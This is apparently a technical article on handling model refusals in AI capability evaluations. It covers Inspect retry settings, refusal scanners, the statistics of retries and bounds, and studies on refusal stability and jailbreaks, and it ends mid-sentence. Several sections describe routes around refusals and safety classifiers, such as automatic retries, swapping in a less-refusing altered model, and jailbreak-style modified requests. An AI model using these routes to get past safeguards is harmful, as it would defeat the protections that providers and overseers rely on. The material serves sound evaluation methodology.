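Evaluators can replace the standard message with a custom function, which Inspect calls after every turn. The function can stop the agent, let it continue, send it a chosen message or return an edited conversation, so it is well suited to holding a refusal detector. If an agent refuses at its fortieth command, it can try again from that point with the results of the first 39 still in place. However, the detector has to judge every turn, which makes false alarms more likely.

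### Turning a refusal into an error

By default, Inspect does not treat a classifier refusal as an error, so the sample goes on to scoring and usually gets zero, as UK AISI notes in *Fallbacks*. Inspect shows a running count of refusals on screen, and the `--log-refusals` option, described in UK AISI's *Log Files*, also writes each one to the log as a warning, but neither starts a new attempt.

`fail_on_refusal` makes Inspect end the sample with an error that names the model and the refusal category. If `retry_refusals` lets the agent retry a refused request *N* times, the sample fails only after *N* + 1 consecutive refusals in one step. `deepagent()` allows three retries by default, so the sample fails at the fourth consecutive refusal.

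Once a refusal is an error, Inspect's general error handling applies to it. The option `retry_on_error` reruns a failed sample up to a chosen number of times and keeps the earlier errors in the sample's record. An evaluator who switches on both options has an automatic rerun of every sample that ends in a classifier refusal, without writing any code. The combination has several side effects:

- The first failed sample stops the whole evaluation unless the evaluator also tells Inspect to tolerate errors.
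- Inspect does not score failed samples. If all the reruns end in refusals too, the sample drops out of the results, and the score changes from one that counts refusals as failures to one that leaves them out. A further option, `score_on_error`, puts these samples back by scoring the final attempt.
- A setting for the whole evaluation also covers the models that grade answers. If a grader refuses to read attack code, the sample fails and the agent gets a new attempt that has nothing to do with its own behaviour. Evaluators can exempt the grader.
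- Some agents from other software run inside the same process as Inspect and catch all errors from their model calls. Such an agent can swallow the refusal error and carry on.

In *Handling Errors*, UK AISI also warns about rerunning samples in general. If certain inputs cause errors more often, the model gets more attempts at them and a higher chance of success. UK AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards whether results on the retried samples differ significantly from the rest. Refusals are almost certain to be spread unevenly across samples, because filters respond to the content of a task.

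### From a scanner's finding to a new sample

None of these settings can use a scanner that reads the transcript for meaning. UK AISI's *Scanners* describes three ways to run such scanners in Inspect. Online scanning reads each transcript as its sample finishes, while the evaluation is still running. Offline scanning reads the logs later, and evaluators typically use it to improve a scanner's instructions and test it against human labels. For both, Inspect writes the findings to a separate `scans/` directory next to the evaluation log, which the retry settings do not use. Evaluators can also use a scanner as one of a task's scorers, which adds its result to the evaluation log as another score, but a score does not start a retry either. If a model declines in its own words and the sample finishes, Inspect treats the sample as complete even if the scanner labels it a critical refusal.

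Running the evaluation again doesn't retry a refused sample either. Inspect's eval sets, which run many evaluations together, automatically retry failed tasks but reuse the samples that finished, including refused samples that scored zero. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* adds that repeating the command after every task is complete has no effect.

The changelog for the eleven releases from 0.3.277 (6 October 2026) to 0.3.287 (31 October) lists no feature that reruns samples flagged by a scanner. In UK AISI's examples of scanner use, people decide how to respond. For example, if a scanner finds that a model keeps calling tools it doesn't have, UK AISI suggests that evaluators might add those tools to the test environment. Evaluators who want the automatic step that Dubois and colleagues proposed have to build it themselves, and Inspect offers at least three places to do so.

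The simplest method is a script that runs after the evaluation. It reads the scanner's results and starts a second evaluation with only the flagged samples. The refusal scanner in Meridian Labs' documentation is suitable because its labels allow the script to retry critical refusals and skip partial ones. Matching old and new attempts requires a permanent identifier for each sample. Inspect's automatic numbering does not work for this if the tasks are in a different order the second time.

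An evaluator can also add the retries while the evaluation runs. Inspect can take its samples from a program called a sample source, which UK AISI documents in *Sample Sources*. Inspect passes each finished sample to the source, which may return follow-up samples. The evaluator could call the refusal scanner here and return the same task whenever it finds a refusal. Since release 0.3.277, a source can rerun a sample under the same identifier, with each run numbered as a further epoch, Inspect's term for a repeat of the same task. The evaluator then has to keep retries separate from planned repeats, or the final score will mix them. Until a fix on 28 October, one of Inspect's functions for reading logs missed samples that a source had added during the run, so an analysis with an older release could have left out the retries.

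The third place to trigger a new attempt is the scoring stage. An error during scoring can make `retry_on_error` rerun the whole sample, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. An evaluator could write a scorer that runs the refusal scanner and raises an error when it finds a refusal. This needs little code, but Inspect would also rerun the sample after a real fault in the scanner, such as a lost connection to its model. Models would then get new attempts at tasks they had already tried and failed.

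Evaluators need to keep the refused attempts, whichever route they choose. Inspect's command for retrying a single evaluation writes a new log and leaves the old one in place, but eval sets delete the logs of failed runs once a retry succeeds, unless the evaluator passes `--no-retry-cleanup`. If `fail_on_refusal` caused the failure, this cleanup may delete the only record of the first refusals, making it impossible to calculate a first-attempt score. When an evaluator changes a score by hand, Inspect keeps the original value and can record who changed it and why.

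### What the model sees on the second attempt

An identical retry resends the conversation as it stood before the refusal, so the model doesn't see the refusal. After a "continue" message, the refusal stays in the conversation and every later request includes it. Repeated refusals can fill the context, as they did for model B4.

After a classifier refusal, the text that triggered the filter often remains in later requests, because agent programs resend the whole conversation on every turn. Dreadnode warns in *Errors & retries*, the documentation for its agent software, that rephrasing a blocked prompt is not enough, because the original stays in the history and the filter usually blocks the request again. Users of the software can run a command that cuts the conversation back to an earlier message before they retry. In a hacking test, the triggering text might be a file that the agent opened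 ten steps earlier, and cutting back that far also removes the work done since.

If a filter cuts off an answer partway and the agent program keeps the partial text, the next attempt starts with that text in its context. This makes it a modified retry, even though the evaluator didn't intend one.

Rerunning the whole sample avoids these problems but loses all the agent's progress. It also gives the model more than a second chance at the refused step, because an agent that chose a hopeless approach before the refusal can choose a better one in the rerun. If the rerun succeeds, the evaluator cannot tell how much of the gain came from avoiding the refusal. Some evaluations save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state during a run. Since release 0.3.287, when Inspect retries a sample from such an evaluation after an error, it resumes from the latest checkpoint instead of starting over.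 The agent therefore keeps its work and possibly also the text that triggered the filter.

### Budgets and caps

Evaluators normally limit how much text, time or money an agent may use on a sample. Refused requests use up these budgets at different rates, under the rules that UK AISI sets out in *Setting Limits*:

| Limit | What it counts | Effect of a refusal and retry |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens (the default token limit) | Everything the model reads and writes | Each request counts the full conversation again |
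| Output tokens | Only what the model writes | A refusal before any output costs nothing |
| Messages | Every message in the conversation | A refusal followed by a "continue" message uses two |
| Clock time | All time since the start | Every retry counts |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting | A refused request counts, because it did not technically fail |

If an agent has built up a conversation of 100,000 tokens and the filter refuses its next request four times, those four requests use 400,000 tokens with the default token limit. The agent has then made no progress but has used 16% of the 2.5 million tokens that the UK institute allowed per attempt in its study. If the fifth request succeeds, the agent continues with fewer tokens left than one that the filter never interrupted. When an agent runs out of tokens, Inspect scores the sample, nearly always as incorrect, and does not record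 an error, so a sample that used all its tokens on refusals never triggers `retry_on_error`.

Whether refused requests should count toward a sample's limits depends on the purpose of the test. It makes sense to exempt them when measuring ability, so that every sample has the same budget for real work, but when measuring how a product performs in use, the delay and expense are part of the result. Inspect's `suspend_limits()` function runs a piece of code without counting its tokens, turns, cost or working time toward the sample's limits, though clock time still counts. UK AISI suggests it for monitors that call a model alongside the agent. A refusal detector inside the agent's loop is one such monitor, and without the exemption it would use the agent's budget.

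Inspect's cap on refusal retries applies to each step separately. An agent with `retry_refusals` set to 3 could be refused twice at each of 50 steps, make 100 extra requests and never reach the cap. Anthropic recommends counting the same way in commercial products, because an agent with subagents can be refused several times in a single turn. In an evaluation, a second cap on retries across the whole sample would stop one model from getting many more retries than another.

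Retry caps at different levels also multiply. With the default settings, `deepagent()` can send a refused request four times. If the evaluator also allows three reruns of each failed sample, the number rises to 16. An eval set retries a failed task up to ten times by default, so the task can run 11 times and produce as many as 176 refused requests at a single step, if each level's count restarts with every retry at the level above.

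### Paying for refusals

Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories. The company says it does this to disrupt attempts to circumvent its safeguards at scale. A person who probes a filter with thousands of slightly different prompts pays for each one, and so does an evaluator whose software retries refused biology tasks. When a filter interrupts an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the partial output in every category. All refused requests, billed or not, count toward the customer's rate limit, so frequent retries can slow the rest of an evaluation.

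Refusals cost little for a single sample. UK AISI's documentation gives an example price of $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5. At that price, a refused request with a 100,000-token conversation costs $0.20, and four of them cost $0.80. For 1,000 such samples, the refusals would cost $800, or less if the provider can reuse text it has already processed. Inspect's cost limit can miss part of this expense. When another model answers in place of the one that refused, Anthropic's response doesn't include the category of the original refusal, so Inspect leaves out the charge for a request declined before any output.

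### A measured loop

*CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) measured a complete detect-and-retry loop on a small language model for security work. After the model answered a prompt, a detector checked the answer for a refusal in about 40 milliseconds. The detector had been right on 96.5% of responses in a separate test. If it detected a refusal, a version of the model altered to refuse less answered the same prompt. The loop allowed at most one such modified retry.

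| Prompts | Refused without the loop | Refusals detected | Retries that gave an answer | Refused with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most aggressive | 70% | 32 | 5 | 60% |
| 100 intermediate | 84% | 81 | 12 | 71% |

Mayoral-Vilches summarises the result on the most aggressive prompts as a fall in the refusal rate from 78% to 60%. The 78% is from the base model, before its security training, so the fall combines the effects of the training and the retry. The retry alone lowered the rate by 10 percentage points. The sample is also small, with 5 successes in 32 retries, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 33%.

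Most retries ended in another refusal, which limited the loop more than missed detections did. On the most aggressive prompts, the detector found at most 32 of the 35 refusals, and retrying the other three would have added about half an answer at the same success rate. In a further test on 80 known refusals, the first retry produced an answer for 24%. A second retry, with a stronger version of the same alteration, succeeded on 6 of the remaining 61, and a third succeeded on none. Allowing more than two retries would only have added requests in that test, although an evaluator who repeats an identical request could see a different pattern.

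The same detector can predict a refusal from the prompt alone. It caught 69% of refusals this way and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts. A prediction takes 58 milliseconds, while a full answer takes about 2.6 seconds, so Mayoral-Vilches proposes sending flagged prompts directly to the altered model or to a stronger one. This saves time in ordinary use, but it would be a poor choice for an evaluation because it leaves no first-attempt score from the original model to compare with.

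The experiment counted refusals, and nobody graded whether the new answers were correct. In the paper's capability test, the model solved 21.1% of the subtasks in Cybench, but Mayoral-Vilches ran that test without the retry loop. The results therefore don't show how many more tasks the model would have solved with retries.

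## How repeating the same request changes the score

Repeating a request can raise the score only if the model or its filter sometimes responds differently to the same input. The gain therefore depends on whether refusals occur at random or on the same tasks every time.

### Random and fixed refusals

Suppose a model refuses each attempt at a task with probability *r*, and solves the task with probability *p* when it engages. Without retries, the expected score is *p*(1 − *r*). With up to *k* retries, a refusal costs the model the task only if it refuses all *k* + 1 attempts. If the attempts are independent, that happens with probability *r*ᵏ⁺¹, so

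after-retry score = *p*(1 − *r*ᵏ⁺¹)

With *r* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, the score is 35% without retries, 45.5% with one retry and 49.6% with three. More retries bring the score closer to 50% but never above it, because retrying stops as soon as the model engages, whether or not it succeeds.

Now suppose that the model always refuses the same 30% of tasks and never refuses the others. The first-attempt score is again 35%, but repeating the request doesn't change it. Real models probably fall between these extremes. The last column of the table shows a model that always refuses 20% of the tasks and refuses the rest with probability 12.5%, so its overall refusal rate is also 30%.

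| Retries allowed | Random refusals | Same 30% always refused | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 45.5% | 35% | 39.4% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 35% | 40.0% |
| No limit | 50% | 35% | 40% |

An evaluator needs one round of retries to distinguish these models. The first retry ends in another refusal 30% of the time if refusals are random, 100% if they are fixed, and 71% in the mixture. Once further retries stop producing new answers, the remaining refusals are probably fixed, and the evaluator would have to change the request or the safeguards to learn more.

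With agents, the score also depends on whether the evaluator repeats one step or the whole sample. If an agent takes 35 steps and each has a 1% chance of a random refusal that ends the attempt, about 30% of samples end that way. Rerunning those samples once raises the score from 35% to about 46%, while allowing one retry at each step raises it to almost 50%. Retrying the step loses its advantage if text that stays in the conversation triggered the filter. Rerunning the whole sample is then more likely to avoid the refusal, since the agent may take a different route.

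### How often a repeated request gets a different response

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how stable refusals are in four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Temperature controls the amount of randomness in the choice of each word. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Averaged over the models, the five responses to a prompt did not all receive the same label for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

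These rates are much lower than random refusals would produce. The models refused about 83% of requests overall. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal, about 60% of prompts would have drawn both a refusal and some other response within five tries. Most of the variation is therefore between prompts, and the formula for random refusals would greatly overstate what retries can achieve. In 87% of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs, none of the 20 responses fully complied. In the rest, the median number of requests needed to get full compliance was about two.

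Stability also depended on the prompt's subject. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that definition, 89% of copyright-related prompts, 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable.

Some of the label changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text five times at temperature 0 for 154 prompts, and the judge still labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. Many other changes were between refusal and partial help. Across all 20 responses, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label, but 11.4% did when partial help counted as refusal.

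For Llama 3.1 8B only, Larsen estimated how often a single test gives a misleading label. One response disagreed with the majority of the 20 for about 7.5% of prompts. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and compared one response with the majority of five, they disagreed for 1.3% of prompts at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. These estimates are slightly too low because the single response also counts toward the majority. Identical retries at temperature 0 will therefore probably change few results, and raising the temperature after a refusal makes the next attempt a modified retry.

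Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, provides more direct evidence from newer commercial models. Jordan sent each of six models 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks once, then resent the prompts that model had refused four more times in fresh conversations, excluding those the benchmarks class as harmful. Two judge models from other companies labelled the responses. Across the four repeats, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a mix of refusals and answers to only 1.9% of its resent prompts, compared with 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

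The figures depend heavily on borderline responses. When Jordan counted a response as a refusal only if both judges called it one, the shares rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan advises readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude and not to rank models by them.

Even so, they suggest that a retry may add little. Among prompts with mixed outcomes, about 42% of the responses complied when Jordan selected them. Suppose that 10% of refused tasks behave like these prompts and the model always refuses the rest. In the worked example, one retry would then add 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.42 × 0.5, or about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points if refusals were random. With a mixed share of 34.5%, it would add about 2 points. The true gain could be larger, because Jordan's mixed group leaves out prompts that got an answer in all four repeats. It could also be smaller, because the 42% was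 partly luck. Jordan chose prompts that had drawn at least one answer, and compliance with the mixed group fell to 23% in a later run.

Jordan's retry analysis covers only refusals that the model wrote, not requests that a provider's filter blocked. In the first round, Opus 5 refused 790 prompts and the filter blocked 794. Inspect's `retry_refusals` option repeats only blocked requests, so Jordan's figures don't measure how often that option works.

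Blocks by a filter may change even less when a request is repeated. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each at temperature 0.7. Four Anthropic models refused every trial in the highest of three risk tiers. A panel of judge models attributed 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues consider this consistent with a filter that returns a few standard refusals, and it fits Anthropic's warning that the same model will usually refuse again. An evaluator who retried those prompts would have sent more requests and got the same score.

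Agents may behave less predictably than chat models, because they can reach a refusal by different routes. *BioSecBench-Refusal* ran each task three times and found that refusals were inconsistent between runs, but it does not give a rate. Evidence from chat prompts may therefore understate how often rerunning an agent helps.

Random variation can also turn answers into refusals, as well as refusals into answers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated its tests with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word. Between runs, 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out. An evaluator who retries only refusals counts the changes from refusal to answer but never sees those from answer to refusal. The score after retries therefore doesn't predict the score of a second full run. In the worked example with random refusals,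 a second full run would again score about 35%.

### False alarms give failures a second chance

Retries can raise a score even when a model never refuses. Suppose it solves a share *p* of its tasks, and the scanner wrongly flags a share *f* of its ordinary failures as refusals. If the evaluator retries each flagged failure once, then

after-retry score = *p* + (1 − *p*)*fp*

With *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2, half of the attempts fail and the scanner flags a fifth of those, or 10% of all attempts. Half of the flagged attempts succeed when retried, so the score rises from 50% to 55% even though the model never refused.

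If the scanner flagged every failure, the formula would become 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is pass@2, or 75% here. False alarms therefore move an ordinary pass rate part of the way toward pass@2. But pass@2 gives every task the same number of chances, and readers can tell this from its name. When retries are undisclosed, the score looks like the result of one attempt per task.

Retrying only real refusals raises the score much less than giving the model several attempts at every task. In the example with 30% random refusals, retrying refused attempts up to three times gives 49.6%, while pass@4 is 82.1%. Retrying refusals cannot raise the score above the model's success rate on attempts it doesn't refuse. Pass@*k* approaches 100% as *k* grows if the model has some chance of succeeding on every task.

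The effect of false alarms on the score depends on the scanner and the tasks. A scanner that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary failures adds only half a point at *p* = 0.5. A false alarm rate of 20% would be very poor for detecting open refusals, but a scanner could reach it if its indirect refusal label also covers models that give up. The inflation is largest on tasks that the model solves about half the time, and a second attempt changes nothing on tasks that it always or never solves. On very hard tasks, where the model succeeds 5% of the time, a scanner that flags half of the failures raises the score by only 2.4 points.

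Retrying every flagged attempt, including successful ones, and keeping only the new result would remove the inflation if false alarms were equally likely after success and failure, because a retry would be as likely to replace a lucky result as an unlucky one. However, the most likely false alarm is a model giving up, which is always a failure, so this rule would not remove the inflation it causes. Some refusal rules are designed to flag only failures. On Cybench, for example, Kassianik and colleagues counted a sample as refused only if it had also failed.

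Real refusals and false alarms usually occur together. If the scanner finds every refusal and also flags a share *f* of ordinary failures, one retry gives

after-retry score = *p*(1 − *r*) × [1 + *r* + *f*(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)]

The term outside the brackets is the first-attempt score, and the sum inside includes the share of samples that get a second attempt. With *r* = 0.3, *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2, the score rises 13 points to 48.0%. Retrying refusals adds 10.5 points, and retrying ordinary failures adds about 2.5.

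### When one model gets more retries than another

A uniform rule such as "retry every refusal once" can give models very different numbers of attempts. Weidener and colleagues tested models on identical prompts, and Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of its trials while Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1%. With about 705 trials for each model, the rule would allow Kimi 667 extra attempts and Llama one.

Retrying detected refusals is reasonable if the evaluator wants to compare ability and every retry replaces a real refusal. False alarms distort the comparison by giving some models more extra attempts than others. Suppose two models never refuse and each solve half of their tasks. The first writes a long explanation when it gives up, and the scanner flags 40% of its failures as refusals. The second submits wrong answers without comment, so the scanner flags none. If retries also succeed half the time, one retry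 per flagged failure raises the first model's score to 60%, while the second model's score stays at 50%.

Retries can also favour one provider when two models are equally capable and refuse equally often. Suppose both models refuse 30% of attempts at random and solve half of the rest. The first model's refusals come from its provider's classifier, while the second model writes its own. If the evaluation software retries only classifier refusals, once per sample, the first model scores 45.5% and the second 35%.

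The agent program also affects the number of retries. LatchBio, one of the organisations behind *BioSecBench-Refusal*, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks with two agent programs, Pi and Claude Code. The model refused more often with Pi on every benchmark tested. On one, it refused 49.3% of the time with Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Outside biosecurity, Claude Opus 5 had refused more often with Claude Code, so using the same program for both models would not equalise the retries.

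### Retries favour the routes that avoid refusals

The formulas assume that a refusal has nothing to do with how well the attempt was going. Grabowski's *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper* shows what happens when that assumption fails. The DeepSeek-V4 paper warns that it is "mathematically incorrect to regenerate unfinished requests from scratch". Long responses are more likely to be interrupted, and a retry may replace a long response with a short one.

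To measure the effect of retries, Grabowski had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100,000 pieces of literature, each in a randomly chosen form. Grabowski then simulated interruptions to 10% of them, with a constant risk per second, and retried each failure until it succeeded. If interruptions are 31 seconds apart on average, a request that takes *t* seconds fails with probability 1 − *e*^(−*t*/31). Haikus took 2.4 seconds and failed 7.4% of the time, while novel chapters took 11.5 seconds and failed 31% of the time. After the retries, the average length had fallen by 19% and the number of novel chapters by 22%. Although every request eventually finished, the collection no longer represented what the model would have written without interruptions.

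Refusals can have a similar effect on agents. Suppose an agent can approach a task directly or by a detour, and tries each half the time. The direct approach works 80% of the time, but the filter always blocks it. The detour works 20% of the time and never triggers the filter. The first-attempt score is 10%, and unlimited reruns raise it to 20%, because every sample eventually takes the detour. Without the filter, the agent would solve 50%. If the two success rates were swapped, reruns would raise the score from 40% to 80%, but the agent would still solve 50% without the filter. The after-retry score can therefore be too low or too high as a measure of ability, even when the scanner makes no mistakes.

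LatchBio's data suggest this problem is realistic. On its biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost immediately, but on its other benchmarks most came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these interrupted runs, the agent had opened an `.h5ad` file, a format for biological data. LatchBio infers that the model was looking at the raw data before it was blocked. An agent that chose to work from a summary might have avoided the block.

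Grabowski notes that truly random failures are safe to retry and that DeepSeek's engineers solved their problem by resuming interrupted requests. Resuming works after a lost connection, but it is less useful after a classifier refusal because the triggering text may still be in the conversation. In either case, evaluators can compare retried samples with the rest, as UK AISI recommends. A difference would not prove bias, since refused tasks may be easier or harder than the others.

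### Why dropping refused tasks can mislead

Excluding refused tasks instead of retrying them gives the model's overall success rate only if the model would have succeeded at the same rate on the tasks it refused as on those it attempted.

Let *a* be the success rate on attempted tasks and *b* the unknown rate on refused tasks. If the model attempted everything, it would score (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*. An evaluator who drops refusals reports *a*, which differs from that score by *r*(*a* − *b*). In the example, the model solves 35 of the 70 tasks it attempts, so *a* is 50%. If it could solve 20% of the other 30, its full score would be 41%, and dropping refusals would overstate its ability by 9 points. If it could solve 80% of them, its full score would be 59%, so the reported 50% would be 9 points too low.

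Taking more samples does not reduce the error in a score based only on attempted tasks, because the model keeps refusing the same kinds of task. LatchBio analysed 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1 and reports that refusals were "not random". The model nearly always refused tasks on pathogen biology. It also refused some less obviously dangerous work, such as interpreting how variants in the human genome affect a patient's response to drugs. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it readily wrote code to clean up data. A score based only on the attempted tasks would therefore mostly measure how well Fable 5.1 handles data processing and animal studies.

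The model answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one therapeutics benchmark, TxBench-PP, and refused all the long-horizon tasks. Few results remained, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 had attempted tasks of different difficulty, so LatchBio found it hard to compare the two models in numbers and described individual improvements instead. For example, Fable 5.1 recognised that repeated samples from the same person are not independent, while Opus 5 treated them as independent.

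Weidener and colleagues found equally strong clustering within protein design. On prompts about harmless human proteins, the four Anthropic models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and all requests to make a protein more stable.

Refused tasks can also be the hardest ones. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, ran agents ten times on each of three biology tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of the task on evading the screening of DNA orders. Models that attempted it generally did worse on it than on the other two. Sonnet 4.6 never refused a task that involved programming a laboratory robot, and solved it every time. Pooling the tasks and dropping the refusals would have removed the hardest task from Sonnet 4.6's average and kept the one it always solved. Liu and colleagues instead report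 "refusal-corrected" accuracy for each task and mark results where the model refused at least 50% or 90% of the samples.

### Best and worst cases

An evaluator who does not know how the model would have done on the refused tasks can still calculate the possible range. In the worst case it would have failed them all, and in the best case it would have solved them all:

(1 − *r*)*a* ≤ full score ≤ (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*

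In the example, the full score lies between 35% and 65%. The lower bound is the first-attempt score, and the width of the range is the refusal rate. These bounds hold whatever the reason for the refusals. For Fable 5.1 on TxBench-PP, the range is 93 points wide, so even if all seven answers were correct, the full score could be anything from 7% to 100%.

The Cybench results from Kassianik and colleagues show how informative the bounds are at different refusal rates:

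| Model | Runs refused | Lower bound | Upper bound | Later run, verified account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 65.8% | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 79.5% | 88.0% | 72.6% |

The bounds for GPT-5.6 Sol are so wide that they exclude almost no possible score. Luna's bounds are narrow, but its later result falls below the lower bound. The bounds account only for what the refused runs could have added to the original results, not for chance in the other runs or the changed conditions of the later run. A complete estimate would add a confidence interval around each bound.

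Retries can narrow the range. The score after retries becomes the new lower bound, and that score plus the share of tasks the model still refuses becomes the new upper bound. If refusals are random, one retry narrows the range from 35–65% to 45.5–54.5%, and three retries narrow it to 49.6–50.4%. If the model always refuses the same tasks, the range stays at 35–65%, which is correct because the retries revealed nothing about those tasks. This calculation assumes that the evaluator retried only real refusals, since retrying answers mistaken for refusals raises both bounds.

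Jordan used the same method for responses that had no label because the two judges disagreed, in an experiment comparing how often a model complied under two conditions. For Opus 5, the judges disagreed on about 3% of responses, and the difference between the conditions had to be between 33.5 and 39.3 points. For Gemini 3 Flash, they disagreed on 20% to 28.5%, and the difference could be from −27.2 to +18.0 points, so even the direction of the effect was unknown. Refusals at that rate could likewise make it impossible to tell which of two models is more capable.

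### A control group of ordinary failures

When evaluators retry the flagged samples, they could draw a random set of unflagged failures as a control group and rerun these equally often, with the same model, settings and budget. The control group's success rate estimates how often retries succeed after failures that involved no refusal. This control is a suggestion based on the arithmetic above, not an established method.

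Of 1,000 samples from the earlier example, the model solves 350, refuses 300 and fails 350 after a real attempt. The scanner flags all the refusals but also 70 of the ordinary failures, so the evaluators retry 370 samples. About 130 succeed, and the score rises from 35% to 48%. The evaluators then rerun 100 of the 280 unflagged failures, and 35 succeed.

Next, evaluators need to count the false alarms by having people read the flagged transcripts. If the readers identify the 70 ordinary failures, the control group's 35% success rate implies that about 25 of the new successes came from retrying those failures. Removing these successes lowers the score to 45.5%, the value for retrying real refusals alone. This estimate is uncertain because the control group is small. With 35 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could be from about 26% to 45%, so the correction could be between 1.8 and 3.1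 percentage points.

If readers can confidently identify each false alarm, the evaluators can remove those retries directly and don't need the control group for the correction. The control group is most useful when the evaluators know only the scanner's approximate error rate, or when readers cannot tell whether a model refused or gave up. It also lets the evaluators report how far the score would rise if every failure got a second attempt. In the example, the score would rise to about 58%, the same as pass@2.

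If flagged samples and ordinary failures succeed equally often on the second attempt, that does not show that the flagged samples were ordinary failures. In this example, real refusals and ordinary failures both succeed 35% of the time, even though the refusals hid some ability. A much higher rate among flagged samples would suggest that refusals had blocked tasks the model could do. A much lower rate could mean that the model kept refusing or that the tasks were harder, so evaluators would need to count repeat refusals separately.

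The correction also assumes that wrongly flagged failures are as likely to succeed on a rerun as unflagged ones. A scanner that misclassifies giving up as refusing will mostly flag failures on hard tasks, and a control group drawn from all failures would then make the correction too large. Evaluators can reduce this problem by matching each flagged sample with an unflagged failure on the same task or one of similar difficulty. Matching is impossible where the model refused every attempt at a task, and for those tasks evaluators have only the best-case and worst-case bounds.

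## How changing the request or the safeguards changes the score

Changing the request or the safeguards before a retry can get the model to attempt tasks that it always refuses when the retry is identical. But the change may affect how well the model does a task as well as whether it attempts it.

### Separating willingness from performance

In the earlier example, a model refuses 30% of tasks and solves half of the rest, for a first-attempt score of 35%. Suppose the evaluators reword the refused tasks and the model now attempts all of them. If the rewording lowers its accuracy on those tasks by a fifth, from 50% to 40%, the after-retry score is 47%.

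More generally, let *c* be the share of refused tasks that the model attempts after the change, and *L* the fraction of its accuracy that the change costs. With refusal rate *r* and success rate *p* as before,

after-retry score = *p*(1 − *r*) + *rcp*(1 − *L*)

A refusal scanner can measure *c*, but the retries alone aren't enough to measure *L*. If the model solves 40% of the retried tasks, the rewording may have lowered the model's performance, or the refused tasks may have been harder to begin with.

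Evaluators can separate the two effects by making the same change to tasks that the model already accepts. Any difference in the score then comes from performance rather than willingness. If the model solves 50 of 100 accepted tasks in their original wording and 40 after the rewording, *L* is 20%. Dividing the 40% score on the retried tasks by 0.8 gives an estimate of 50% for what the model would have scored on them if the rewording hadn't lowered its performance.

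This estimate assumes that the change lowers the score as much on refused tasks as on accepted ones. It also needs more than 100 tasks. With 100, if the two runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that 10-point drop extends from a 4-point gain to a 24-point drop.

Changing the request can also improve performance. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten ordinary prompts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that the models had no reason to refuse. Accuracy averaged 53.7% when the prompt asked directly for the answer and 78.5% with the best prompt for each model. If evaluators use a better prompt only on refused tasks, part of the gain comes from the better prompt rather than from avoiding refusals, and models that refuse more often benefit more.

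Applying the change to the whole test treats every task alike, but the loss of accuracy then affects every task. A change that removes all refusals but reduces accuracy by a relative 40% would lower the example model's score from 35% to 30%. An evaluator who saw only the two scores might conclude that refusals had not hidden any of the model's ability.

### When getting past a refusal costs ability

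The best measurements of this drop in score come from research on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. For an evaluator, a jailbreak is an extreme kind of modified retry.

Early papers often counted a jailbreak as successful if the model didn't refuse. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared that rule with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a keyword search for refusals rated the responses 0.48 higher on average than people did. Many responses contained neither a refusal nor any useful information.

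Souly and colleagues suspected that the attacks were making the answers worse, so they designed two experiments in which the model's willingness to answer could not affect the result. In one, they gave altered harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developer had trained it to drop its safety behaviour. In the other, the test on accepted tasks described above, they altered harmless exam questions in the same ways and gave them to GPT-4o. Of the 37 kinds of alteration they used, those that most reduced refusals in three ordinary models tended to lower Dolphin's and GPT-4o's scores.

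The StrongREJECT benchmark combines willingness and quality in one number. A refusal scores zero, and any other response gets the average of its ratings for how specific and convincing it is. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, instead scores knowledge, resistance to attack and the harmfulness of answers separately. Evaluators can measure harmfulness only when the model answers, so a harmfulness score has the same selection problem as a pass rate that excludes refusals.

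Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the cost its usual name and a definition:

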